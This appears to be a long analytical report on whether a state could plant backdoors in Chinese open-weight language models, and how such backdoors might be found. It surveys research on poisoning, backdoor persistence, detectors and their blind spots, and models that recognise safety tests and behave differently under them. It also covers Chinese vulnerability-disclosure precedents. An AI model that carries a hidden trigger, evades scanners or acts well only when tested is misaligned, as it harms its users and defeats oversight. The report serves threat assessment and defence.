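The value of such a backdoor depends on the agent's permissions. A spy would gain little from an agent that can read only one folder and needs a person's approval before it runs a command, but could gain a great deal from one that administers a company's servers overnight.

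### How well researchers can plant one

Researchers have planted working backdoors in many models, all far smaller than the champion labs' best. The best-known early demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a particular year, and then to write insecure code. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the behaviour survived later safety training, which rewarded the models for being helpful, honest and harmless. Hubinger's team controlled the training directly, as an intelligence service working through a lab might.

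Planting a simple backdoor takes very few poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. One hundred were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

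This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, cautions that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents is most alarming if the attacker is an outsider who can only publish text and hope a lab collects it. A lab acting on orders could use as many as it liked. The small number would matter more to a recruited employee, who would have to hide the documents from colleagues.

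*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in planting backdoors in AI agents. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poisoned text making up 0.1 percent of the data in the first stage, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The largest agent issued the harmful command in 92.7 percent of test cases when the trigger was something that would occur naturally in the target's own work, but in only 10.5 percent when the attacker had to supply an unusual trigger. Both figures somewhat overstate the attack's reliability, because a case counted as a success if the agent issued the command in any of 32 attempts.

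The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. But the harmful command was always the same, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether anyone could plant more flexible behaviour as durably. One example they give of such behaviour is an agent that writes flaws tailored to each customer's code, which is roughly what an intelligence service would want from a coding assistant.

Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia in August that current models have difficulty reliably retaining such triggers. He called a backdoor "theoretically possible" but knew of no documented case. Hu and colleagues' results, published two months later, show that a small model can retain one kind of trigger very well and another poorly, so his doubt now seems right for some triggers but too general.

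Spies could also use an unreliable backdoor to steal information, because it has to work only once and a busy AI agent may encounter the trigger many times. It would be less useful for sabotage that has to happen at a set time, such as shutting down a port on a particular night.

### Whether it would survive the customer's own training

Many companies retrain a downloaded model before they use it, and this usually weakens a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues planted backdoors in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, then retrained the models as an unsuspecting company might, first on examples of completed software tasks and then by rewarding them for solving new ones. They also made versions hardened to resist this retraining. The table shows how often the trigger worked in 100 test cases.

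| Model size (parameters) | Before the company's training | After it | After it, hardened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 8% | 36% |

Training on worked examples caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and the later training with rewards barely changed what remained. A state that prepared its backdoor for customers' training could therefore preserve much more of it than one that didn't, though not all of it.

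Real customers may train their models more heavily than this. When Anysphere built Composer 2 for Cursor, it put Kimi K2.5 through a further round of general training before the two later stages. Souly and colleagues found that continued general training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 percent of a standard set of software tasks, but the version with the backdoor solved only 6.7 percent. Customers would notice a drop that large. A major lab could probably plant a backdoor with less damage to performance, but this experiment doesn't show that it could.

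Other studies found that backdoors partly survive retraining. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical backdoors lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of retraining. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), one backdoor's success rate fell to about 40 percent after training on an unrelated task. Censorship can also weaken when developers adapt a model. Semafor described a DeepSeek model whose answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China, while a model that developers had derived from it gave the opposite answer.

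Nobody knows how these results apply to a model as large as Kimi K3. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models were easier to subvert, and Souly and colleagues note that *Sleeper Agents* also found backdoors more persistent in larger models. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that a larger model retained less of a planted bias. After later training, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 percent of the bias, while a 1.3-billion-parameter model kept less than 15 percent.

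On this evidence, a backdoor would survive best among users who run the weights as published. Many of them will be organisations without the engineers to retrain a model. Companies like Anysphere, whose products reach many programmers, are more likely to weaken a backdoor by retraining the model, without knowing it was there.

### No control after release

A hacker can choose a target first, but someone planting a backdoor in a model has to do it before release, without knowing who will use the model. Some of the most valuable targets won't use it. Booz Allen notes that the Pentagon and some other American agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems, for contractors as well as employees. A backdoor built for American military networks might therefore never reach them.

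The service could not correct a mistake or add a target after the model was released. Hu and colleagues' backdoor would partly get around this, since it made the agent fetch instructions that an attacker could change later. But the agent would have to connect to the attacker's server, and the company could block that.

The service might not have long to use a backdoor, either, because users could soon switch to a newer model. Uren described capable open-weight models arriving "every other week" in July. Organisations that neglect their software would keep an old model longer, but hackers can often get into those organisations anyway.

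A backdoor would also be more dangerous to Chinese users of the same weights now that many of them run agents. In March, millions of people in China connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to models such as Qwen, according to CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Remler's study. Alibaba could keep its hosted version of Qwen clean, but that would not protect a Chinese company or army unit that ran its own copy.

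### What China gets without the labs

Chinese intelligence already collects a great deal without tampering with the labs' products. The best-known recent example is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group whose campaign against telecoms companies became public in 2024. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) reports that the intrusions went back to at least 2019, and that the FBI told at least 600 organisations that the group was interested in their systems. The hackers targeted Donald Trump's and JD Vance's phone conversations. They also broke into the systems American telecoms companies use to handle wiretap requests, which could help China learn whom American investigators were watching.

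The group may also have read congressional email. Reuters' *China hacked email systems of US congressional committee staffers, FT reports* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the group reached email systems used by staff of several House committees, including the one on China that later investigated Chinese AI models. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed it as "unfounded speculation and accusations".

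Much of this needed no rare skill, because some of the flaws the hackers used dated from 2018 and many telecoms companies had never installed the available fixes. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the American government was warned four years earlier that weaknesses in the country's telecoms networks had created a "perilous" situation.

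Customers seem not to have held the exposure of Chinese hacking against AI labs such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In August 2025 the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and partner agencies in 12 other countries linked hacking that partly overlapped with Salt Typhoon to three Chinese companies. Those companies supply the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, and they have no popular AI model whose reputation could suffer. By Fedasiuk's figures, Chinese models grew from 1 percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later, while details of the hacking were still coming out.

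#### The Chinese carriers

China's state-owned telecoms companies may offer another way in. By 2022, American regulators had refused or withdrawn licences for three of them: China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. In August 2026, *Stranger Pings*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, found that the companies had still kept equipment and network links in the United States. The regulators could stop them from selling certain services but had no power to make them remove their hardware.

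*Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a House committee counted 143 active network assets in American facilities. The committee also found China Mobile's international network at least 192 times in routes leading to Salt Typhoon's servers. It acknowledges that this routing evidence isn't definitive, and it doesn't allege that China Mobile's American staff knew of Salt Typhoon's campaign. Internet traffic crosses many companies' networks, so appearing on a route is weak evidence of taking part in an attack.

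The evidence from older incidents is somewhat stronger. According to The Record's *Chinese telcos maintain deep US presence despite Salt Typhoon links*, the committee tied China Telecom and other state-backed carriers to several incidents in which American internet traffic went through Chinese networks. Many may have been accidents, but the committee says the Justice Department and other agencies concluded that several were meant to expose data to interception or alteration. Chinese experts told Global Times that the committee's claims "lack factual basis" (Chen, 2026, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). The findings are clearer evidence that China had opportunities to spy through the carriers than that it used them.

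#### Hosted services and lost access

Hosted AI services can also give an intelligence service a lot of information. Fedasiuk notes that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model through its paid interface could contain up to 100,000 words. A start-up that built its internal coding assistant on that interface would send parts of its code to China with every request.

Hackers who break into a network can lose their access. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) describes how the American phone company T-Mobile searched its network for months in 2024 before its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised machine at a data centre near Seattle. A backdoor might survive a search like that, because the company would have no obvious reason to remove its AI model. But expelled hackers can immediately look for another way in, while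 an intelligence service whose backdoor failed would have to wait for another model release.

### What a backdoor would add

Because China has these alternatives, the value to weigh against the labs' reputation is how much a backdoor would add to what China could get anyway, rather than the full value of the secrets the backdoor could reach.

A backdoor is worth most against targets that hackers struggle to reach. As an invented example, suppose a backdoor had a 20 percent chance of getting a ministry's documents, and hackers had a 70 percent chance of getting them by other means. If the two methods succeeded or failed independently, using both would raise China's chance from 70 to 76 percent. Against a better-defended ministry, where the hackers' chance was only 5 percent, the same backdoor would raise China's chance to 24 percent.

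A backdoor would help Beijing steal secrets its hackers couldn't reach only if the target defended its network well, avoided Chinese hosted services, and ran a Chinese model without much retraining. The target would also have to give the model's agents access to its secrets and some connection to the outside. The privacy-conscious manufacturers that Pierre Baque told Nikkei Asia about could come to meet these conditions, for example if a chipmaker let an agent work on its unreleased designs and also search the web. A foreign ministry that avoided American AI services for similar reasons might meet them too.

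Software suppliers are another possible target, because their products reach organisations that would never install a Chinese model. A flaw that Qwen wrote into an accounting program could end up inside the Pentagon despite its ban. The possible gain is large, but all five steps in the coding example would have to succeed, and the intelligence service would have little control over which customers bought the program.

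A backdoor used for disruption, unlike one used for spying, would not need to send data back to Beijing. A backdoored agent that managed machines on a closed network could damage them without any outside connection, and ordinary hackers would find that network very hard to enter. A backdoor would add less against infrastructure connected to the internet, because the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon has already broken into such systems in the United States.

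Nobody has published an estimate of how many organisations meet these conditions. Probably few do today, because an organisation careful enough to keep hackers out is also likely to limit what its agents can do. The number should grow as companies trust agents with more of their work, so a backdoor in a model released in 2028 could be worth considerably more than one in a model released now.

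## The chance that a backdoor would be found

A backdoor is useful only while it stays secret. Publishing the weights makes discovery more likely, because anyone who downloads a Qwen model can test it for years without Alibaba's knowledge. Unlike customers of a hosted service, who can only send it questions, people with the weights can also examine the calculations inside the model, which sometimes reveal more than its answers.

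Published weights are also permanent evidence. Before release, an intelligence service could test its backdoor against every known detection tool and adjust it until none detected it. It could not test against tools that researchers invent later and run on archived copies. If, for illustration, a backdoor had a 5 percent chance of being discovered each year, the chance over ten years would be about 40 percent. Most users would have replaced the model by then, but the news could still hurt whatever Chinese labs were selling at the time.

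An investigator may show that a model writes worse code for one customer, but cannot tell from the model's weights whether anyone intended it to.

### What the TrojAI programme could detect

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods the programme's research teams settled on.

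Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has similar models to compare. In very large models, a backdoor's traces are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to an input that causes it. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew larger.

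In a 2024 test on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Every backdoor in that test worked more than 95 percent of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors. Their accuracy varied widely, and the worst did about as well as random guessing. By contrast, in an earlier test on question-answering models, most detectors lost little accuracy when the backdoors were weaker.

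A state could make a backdoor harder to find by making it less reliable, which would matter little to spies who needed it to work only once.

The perfect scores came in favourable conditions. The teams could practise on sample models with known backdoors, and Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily became too closely fitted to a particular round of tests. Nobody has a set of Kimi K3 models labelled clean or poisoned to practise on. The programme also left out agents and models with more than 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times that many.

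### Microsoft's scanner and newer methods

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published in February, describes a scanner that can search a model without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. It relies on three regularities:

- **Leaked training text.** Language models memorise some of what they learn from. When testers feed a backdoored model only the markers that normally begin a conversation, it may reproduce parts of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
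- **Unusual attention.** When the trigger appears, the model's calculations concentrate on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much more predictable.
- **Loose triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a garbled version of it, often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner collects the leaked text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly the model reacts to them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, or 88 percent, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

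Backdoors that made models write insecure code were harder to find, because the output differed each time. The scanner found a working trigger in most of six such models. An intelligence service would probably want this kind of varied output. The tests also covered only models of up to 14 billion parameters, with backdoors that Microsoft had planted. A state that had read about the scanner could try to train a model that did not leak the poisoned examples. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

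*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can point to the general subject of a trigger. In one 7-billion-parameter model, a marker containing the word "deployment" set off the backdoor. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set it off. An investigator would have a good lead but would still have to find the exact trigger.

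A backdoor is easier to detect when it is active than when it is dormant. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that patterns inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters separated prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers, which only made the models switch from English to French or German. Simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity did similarly well in TrojAI, again with known triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an experiment in which such detectors detected that a model was about to misbehave even though they had not been trained on the trigger. A company that ran such a detector continuously might catch a backdoor the first time it was triggered.

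Companies can also monitor what an agent does. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in open-weight agents, proposes defences that inspect each request an agent makes to its tools. But it cites an attack in which agents disguised the theft of users' information as ordinary document searches, and two widely available guardrail programs failed to stop the theft.

These methods make frequent use of a backdoor risky, because each theft could leave a record that leads investigators to the trigger. A backdoor meant for sabotage could stay inactive until the attack, so monitoring would give no earlier warning. Finding it before then would depend on scanning the weights or on a leak from the people who planted it.

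### Backdoors that no tester could find

Even better tools might never find some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that such backdoors are possible in certain models, assuming that standard cryptographic methods are secure.

One of their proofs uses digital signatures, the codes that let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. An attacker can alter any model so that it misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester could try inputs for years without triggering the backdoor, because triggering it would require forging a signature. This hides the backdoor from people who can only run the model, but someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

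The other proof applies even when inspectors have the weights and the training data. It is limited to particular learning methods that begin by generating random features, which are randomly chosen calculations on the input. The attacker follows the prescribed method and uses the prescribed data, but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly.

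Both results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and labs do not train language models with the methods the stronger proof covers. So the paper shows that an inspection that finds nothing can't in general rule out a backdoor, but not that anyone could hide one this well in Qwen.

Attackers most often plant backdoors in language models by poisoning the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) found that a defender with similar examples can learn any trigger rule that an attacker can teach this way. If a model learns the rule from 1,000 examples, each labelled as containing the trigger or not, a defender with a similar set of 1,000 could run the same training and learn the same rule. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked well for the attacker and resisted reconstruction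 by the defender.

Kaneko's proof offers limited reassurance because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which are hard to get before an attack. The proof is about working out the trigger's rule once such examples exist, which he distinguishes from detecting that a model has a backdoor at all. It also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as other researchers have done. A recruited employee who could only slip documents into the training data would face Kaneko's limit, but a lab acting on state orders could avoid it by editing the weights.

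### Inspections of Chinese models

Several organisations have tested Chinese models for some kind of untrustworthy behaviour, but few have looked for hidden triggers.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency found no technical backdoors in DeepSeek's models and no misleading functions beyond "boilerplate responses" about Chinese foreign policy and the Communist Party, according to Thorbecke's Taipei Times column. She doesn't describe how the agency searched or how many planted backdoors its methods would have caught, so the finding is hard to weigh. It is good evidence against a crude backdoor but much weaker evidence against a carefully hidden one.

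Other European inspectors looked for propaganda. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes three recent assessments, including one in which Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek left out key facts about Estonian security and added Chinese propaganda. That is a serious fault in a model that advises officials, but anyone who asks the model the same questions can see it.

#### Cognition

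According to a post by Cognition, the original Kimi K2.7 completed 87 percent of a set of tasks that other models refuse because of human-rights concerns. Cognition trained its own version to behave more like American models.

Cognition could not reproduce CrowdStrike's results in newer models, but it knew which trigger to test because CrowdStrike had already described it. A secret trigger could be anything. Cognition also has a commercial interest in finding that its product is safe. And because it had retrained Kimi, its result for the finished product is weaker evidence about the weights that Moonshot published.

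#### The American government

The American government's published tests have mostly measured things other than backdoors. MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* summarises what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded about DeepSeek. The security problems included the weakness to agent hijacking that Remler cites. *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a critical essay, points out that CAISI's September 2025 evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or stolen data, and argues that CAISI made ordinary weaknesses sound like a security scare.

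CAISI later measured the abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then examined how well Kimi K3 could hack in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A model can do well or badly on these tests whether or not it has a hidden trigger.

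#### Booz Allen

Booz Allen released the largest of these code studies on 5 June 2026. Its testers gave eight coding tasks to four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They varied one phrase in the instructions that said who the code was for, using 27 versions that ranged from an American federal agency to a local football fan club. They repeated key tests up to 15 times because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

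In Booz Allen's tests, Claude's code had 18 percent fewer vulnerabilities when the user seemed to work for the US government. Code from every Chinese model tested except Kimi got worse in that case. Booz Allen reported that Kimi also performed best overall, so Chinese origin alone can't explain the results.

The study has two weaknesses beyond those that outside experts raised. The testers ran 3,389 trials but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* attributes this gap to refusals. If a model refuses some customers more often than others, the remaining code may not be a fair sample. The appendix also says the Chinese models refused politically sensitive tasks about China "in all cases" while accepting matching tasks about Russia. However, its chart shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80 percent.

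#### The October study of Qwen3-Coder

The 19 percent gap that Arghire reported comes from Hirundo, a company that sells modified AI models. Luria (2026) describes two more gaps in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*. Apps written for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the instructions asked for secure code, apps for an American defence contractor were still 27 percent more likely to be hackable than those for a customer with no stated identity.

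Hirundo then trained the model to remove its alignment with the Communist Party's political positions. All three gaps disappeared, and the new version built working apps as often as the original on ten other tasks. Hirundo publishes the new version, so it had an interest in showing that the original needed fixing. By 1 November, nobody outside the company had replicated the result and Alibaba's Qwen team had not responded, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

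### Why weaker code differs from sabotage

The weaker code that CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo found is a defect, and a company whose app leaks its users' data may not care whether anyone planned it. But the weaker code lacks the specific, reliable flaw an intelligence service would want. Booz Allen writes that its results describe average behaviour over many uses, and that the models "did not generate backdoors" in the code.

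Some evidence also suggests that the weaker code has an innocent cause, or at least a political one. One explanation for the results in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, is that R1 had learned to associate politically sensitive words with negative characteristics. When Booz Allen asked MiniMax's model for air-defence software, the model quoted in its visible reasoning a rule from its training against helping with military work, then wrote the program anyway. The code was buggier than usual and referred to six software packages that did not exist. This supports the idea that weaker code is a side effect of training models to avoid certain subjects, as does Hirundo's finding that the gaps disappeared when the company removed the political training.

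None of this rules out intent. MiniMax's answer is a single example, and Hirundo's retraining might also have removed a planted trigger that depended on political subjects. A state that wanted to be able to deny planting a flaw could prefer one that looked like carelessness, though such a flaw would be much less useful.

Models can also develop triggers that nobody planted. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found that these "natural" backdoors are common in ordinary models trained on code. In one code-search model, changing the name "path" to "filename" moved an insecure example from sixth to second in the results. Reese and colleagues also found accidental triggers, which often caused false alarms, in other kinds of AI. So finding an odd word that makes Qwen misbehave would not prove sabotage unless the behavior was too specific to be an accident, such as an agent sending files to a particular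 server.

### How much a clean result proves

Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model, including in the studies published since Semafor's July report. This is reassuring only to the extent that the inspections were likely to find one.

If 100 of 1,000 models had backdoors, the chance that any one model was compromised would be 10 percent. A test that caught 30 percent of backdoors and never raised a false alarm would flag 30 models. Of the 970 that passed, 70 would still have backdoors, so a clean result would lower the probability only from 10 percent to about 7 percent. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the true starting probability or how many state-made backdoors current tests would catch.

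If a test caught 88 percent of backdoors, as Microsoft's scanner did for backdoors that produce a fixed output, a clean result would lower the probability of a backdoor to just over 1 percent. But that rate comes from much smaller models and simpler backdoors than those at issue here. Repeating a test also adds little if it misses the same backdoors each time, so clean results from ten agencies using the same scanner could be little more reassuring than one.

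Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that several Chinese models recognised safety tests and adjusted their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on the laboratory's measure of this ability. This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though it isn't evidence of a backdoor. Someone planting a backdoor could use the same ability to keep it inactive during suspected tests.

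The American government hasn't published proof of a backdoor, which is also hard to interpret. Officials who want to restrict Chinese models have a strong reason to publish any proof they have, so its absence is modest evidence that they haven't found a backdoor. But an intelligence agency that discovered a trigger might keep it secret to protect its sources or to use the backdoor itself.

The public record makes a crude or widely used backdoor unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against one that waits for a rare trigger, because hardly anyone has published a search that could find it.

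### Discovery and attribution

A backdoor would hurt China's reputation only if investigators found it, established who planted it, and convinced others that they were right.

Investigators could easily tell whether a third party had altered a copy by comparing the suspect file with the one on Moonshot's official page. It would be much harder to show whether the culprit was the lab's managers, one employee, an outsider who poisoned public web pages or the Chinese state. The training data and internal messages that could settle the matter would be in China, where the intelligence law punishes people who leak the services' secrets. The best evidence might come from how someone used the backdoor, for example if it sent stolen documents to a server that Chinese hackers had used before.

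This uncertainty reduces the loss Beijing should expect from planting a backdoor. Suppose there were a 30 percent chance that someone would find it. If investigators could then always convincingly blame the state, the loss from being blamed would have to be more than about three times the value of the access to deter Beijing. If they could do so only half the time, the loss would have to be nearly seven times that value.

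That calculation somewhat overstates the value of deniability. The lab would lose customers no matter who planted the backdoor, and foreign governments that already distrust Beijing would not wait for proof before banning Chinese models.

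## How governments have chosen between access and trust

Outsiders don't know how China's leaders would respond to a proposal to put a backdoor in Qwen. But those leaders have had to choose before between keeping the trust of foreigners or software developers and giving security officials something they wanted, and Western governments have faced similar choices. The known cases are a biased sample, because plans that went ahead sometimes leak, while a plan that a cautious leader rejected would usually leave no public trace. The cases are therefore better evidence of what governments are willing to do than of how often they hold back.

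### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

The closest Chinese case involves Alibaba, the company that makes Qwen. On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in Log4j. Developers have built this free program, which records what other software does, into thousands of products. An attacker who could get Log4j to record a specially written message could take control of the machine. American government analysts gave the flaw the highest possible severity score.

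The engineer followed the custom among security researchers of telling the people who can fix a flaw and giving them time to do so. The flaw became public on 9 December, before most users had a fix. According to the Chinese government's account in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official American inquiry, Alibaba told China's industry ministry on 13 December. That was 19 days after Apache learned of the flaw and four days after it became public.

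The ministry responded by suspending Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*. The Post, which Alibaba owns, relied on a Chinese business newspaper for this report. The ministry published no statement, and Chinese officials did not answer when the American inquiry asked about a penalty. Alibaba Cloud said it had followed "industry practice" and had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Says It Didn’t Know Severity of Bug* (2021).

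By penalizing Alibaba, the ministry risked foreign developers' confidence that Chinese researchers would report flaws to the people who could fix them. The Cyber Safety Review Board feared that the penalty would discourage such reports. But the ministry seems to have objected because Alibaba didn't tell it about the flaw, not because Alibaba told Apache, and losing a partnership is a mild punishment for a company of Alibaba's size.

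If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days of emailing Apache, Chinese officials would have known about one of the worst flaws in years almost two weeks before the public did. There is no evidence they would have misused it. The American inquiry found no sign in classified or industry data that Chinese hackers had used the flaw before 9 December. One company saw suspicious activity on 1 and 2 December, but thought it looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's example.

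The case also weakens the idea that a Chinese company automatically serves the state. Alibaba's engineer acted as an American engineer would have, and officials corrected the company only afterwards, presumably expecting it to act differently next time.

### Where the vulnerability reports go

The rules behind the penalty had been in force for less than four months. China's internet regulator, police ministry and industry ministry issued them in July 2021. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, explains that companies doing business in China must report software vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available unless they coordinate with both the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not exaggerate how serious a flaw is or publish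 code that shows how to exploit it.

The 48-hour duty may not have covered Log4j, which was Apache's product rather than Alibaba's. The Record summarised the rule as a duty on vendors. Cary and Del Rosso think it also covers products a company merely uses, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, also says companies running networks must report the flaws they discover. The penalty suggests the ministry prefers this broader reading.

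Cary and Del Rosso traced how a report can travel from a company to people who hack for the state:

1. The company enters the flaw in the industry ministry's database.
2. The ministry shares it with the police ministry and with CNCERT, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
3. CNCERT runs a database of its own and gives partner organisations access to the reports.
4. Those partners include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau, and Topsec, an army contractor that has been connected to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem.

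The Ministry of State Security also collects vulnerabilities directly, through a database it runs that 151 cybersecurity companies were supplying by 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that these companies must provide at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, including at least 141 critical ones. Nobody outside the system can count how many the companies actually hand over.

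There is some evidence that Chinese hackers use the flaws these databases collect. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the security ministry had delayed listing serious flaws in its database, probably so that hackers could use them first. The ministry then removed the historical data from its website. Lawfare reports that employees of i-SOON, a Chinese hacking contractor, believed that provincial security agencies passed them flaws that researchers had found in a hacking competition. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use previously unknown flaws more often after the 2021 rules took effect and thought the rules were a likely cause, though it had less than a year of data.

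The rules also seem to have reduced how much China tells others about security flaws. CNCERT published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems in its database from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting its own flaws to the industry ministry and getting no reports about its products in return.

Defence plausibly explains part of this. If Chinese security companies can see reports early, they can learn to detect attacks before a fix exists. The Cyber Safety Review Board found only that Beijing could use the rules to exploit new flaws. Cary and Del Rosso show that reports can reach hackers, but not that any particular report did.

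Beijing therefore accepted some foreign distrust in return for early knowledge of software flaws. It did so in a published regulation and has suffered little for it, since foreign companies with business in China have mostly had to comply. This only partly resembles planting a backdoor, because learning of an accidental flaw does not damage the product. But the rules show that the industry ministry, which has good reason to want Chinese software to sell abroad, is willing to run a system that passes information about flaws to the intelligence services.

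### Gitee and Didi

Two other cases show Beijing putting control ahead of a Chinese technology business, though neither involved spying on foreigners.

China's industry ministry backed Gitee, the country's main site for sharing source code, as an alternative to GitHub, the American site that most of the world uses. Borak, in *China pins its hopes on Gitee as an open source alternative*, described Chinese developers' fear of losing access to foreign open-source technology as relations with the United States worsened. In 2022 Gitee temporarily made its public projects private so that staff could review them by hand, and said it would review every new project before publication. Feng, in *Gitee, China’s answer to GitHub, to review all code*, reported that Gitee gave no reason, saying only that it had been "forced out of necessity".

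The site then had 8 million users and more than 20 million projects, compared with 83 million users and 200 million projects on GitHub. The review made the site less attractive to the programmers China was trying to keep. Most observers assumed that censors had demanded the review. If so, censorship took priority over an official goal very close to the one that open models now serve.

GitHub's own history is evidence to the contrary. Chinese authorities blocked the site in 2013 but, unusually, reversed the block after programmers protested. They have mostly tolerated it since, even though people use it to post politically sensitive material. A large enough loss to China's software industry can therefore change the censors' minds, at least when those affected can see the cause and complain. Programmers could not complain about a secret backdoor until it was too late to prevent the damage.

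The crackdown on Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, cost far more. Didi raised about $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. The internet regulator announced a cybersecurity review on 2 July and ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app on 4 July. The Wall Street Journal reported that the regulator had earlier suggested postponing the listing. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, when its shares were trading more than 80% below their offer price. The following month the regulator fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. The regulator said Didi's handling of data had also created serious national security risks, but did not describe them.

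In the Didi case, the regulator put control of data ahead of foreign investors' trust. Beijing accepted immediate, certain losses, whereas a backdoor would bring losses only if somebody found it. The case is therefore evidence against the view that economic interests reliably restrain China's security officials.

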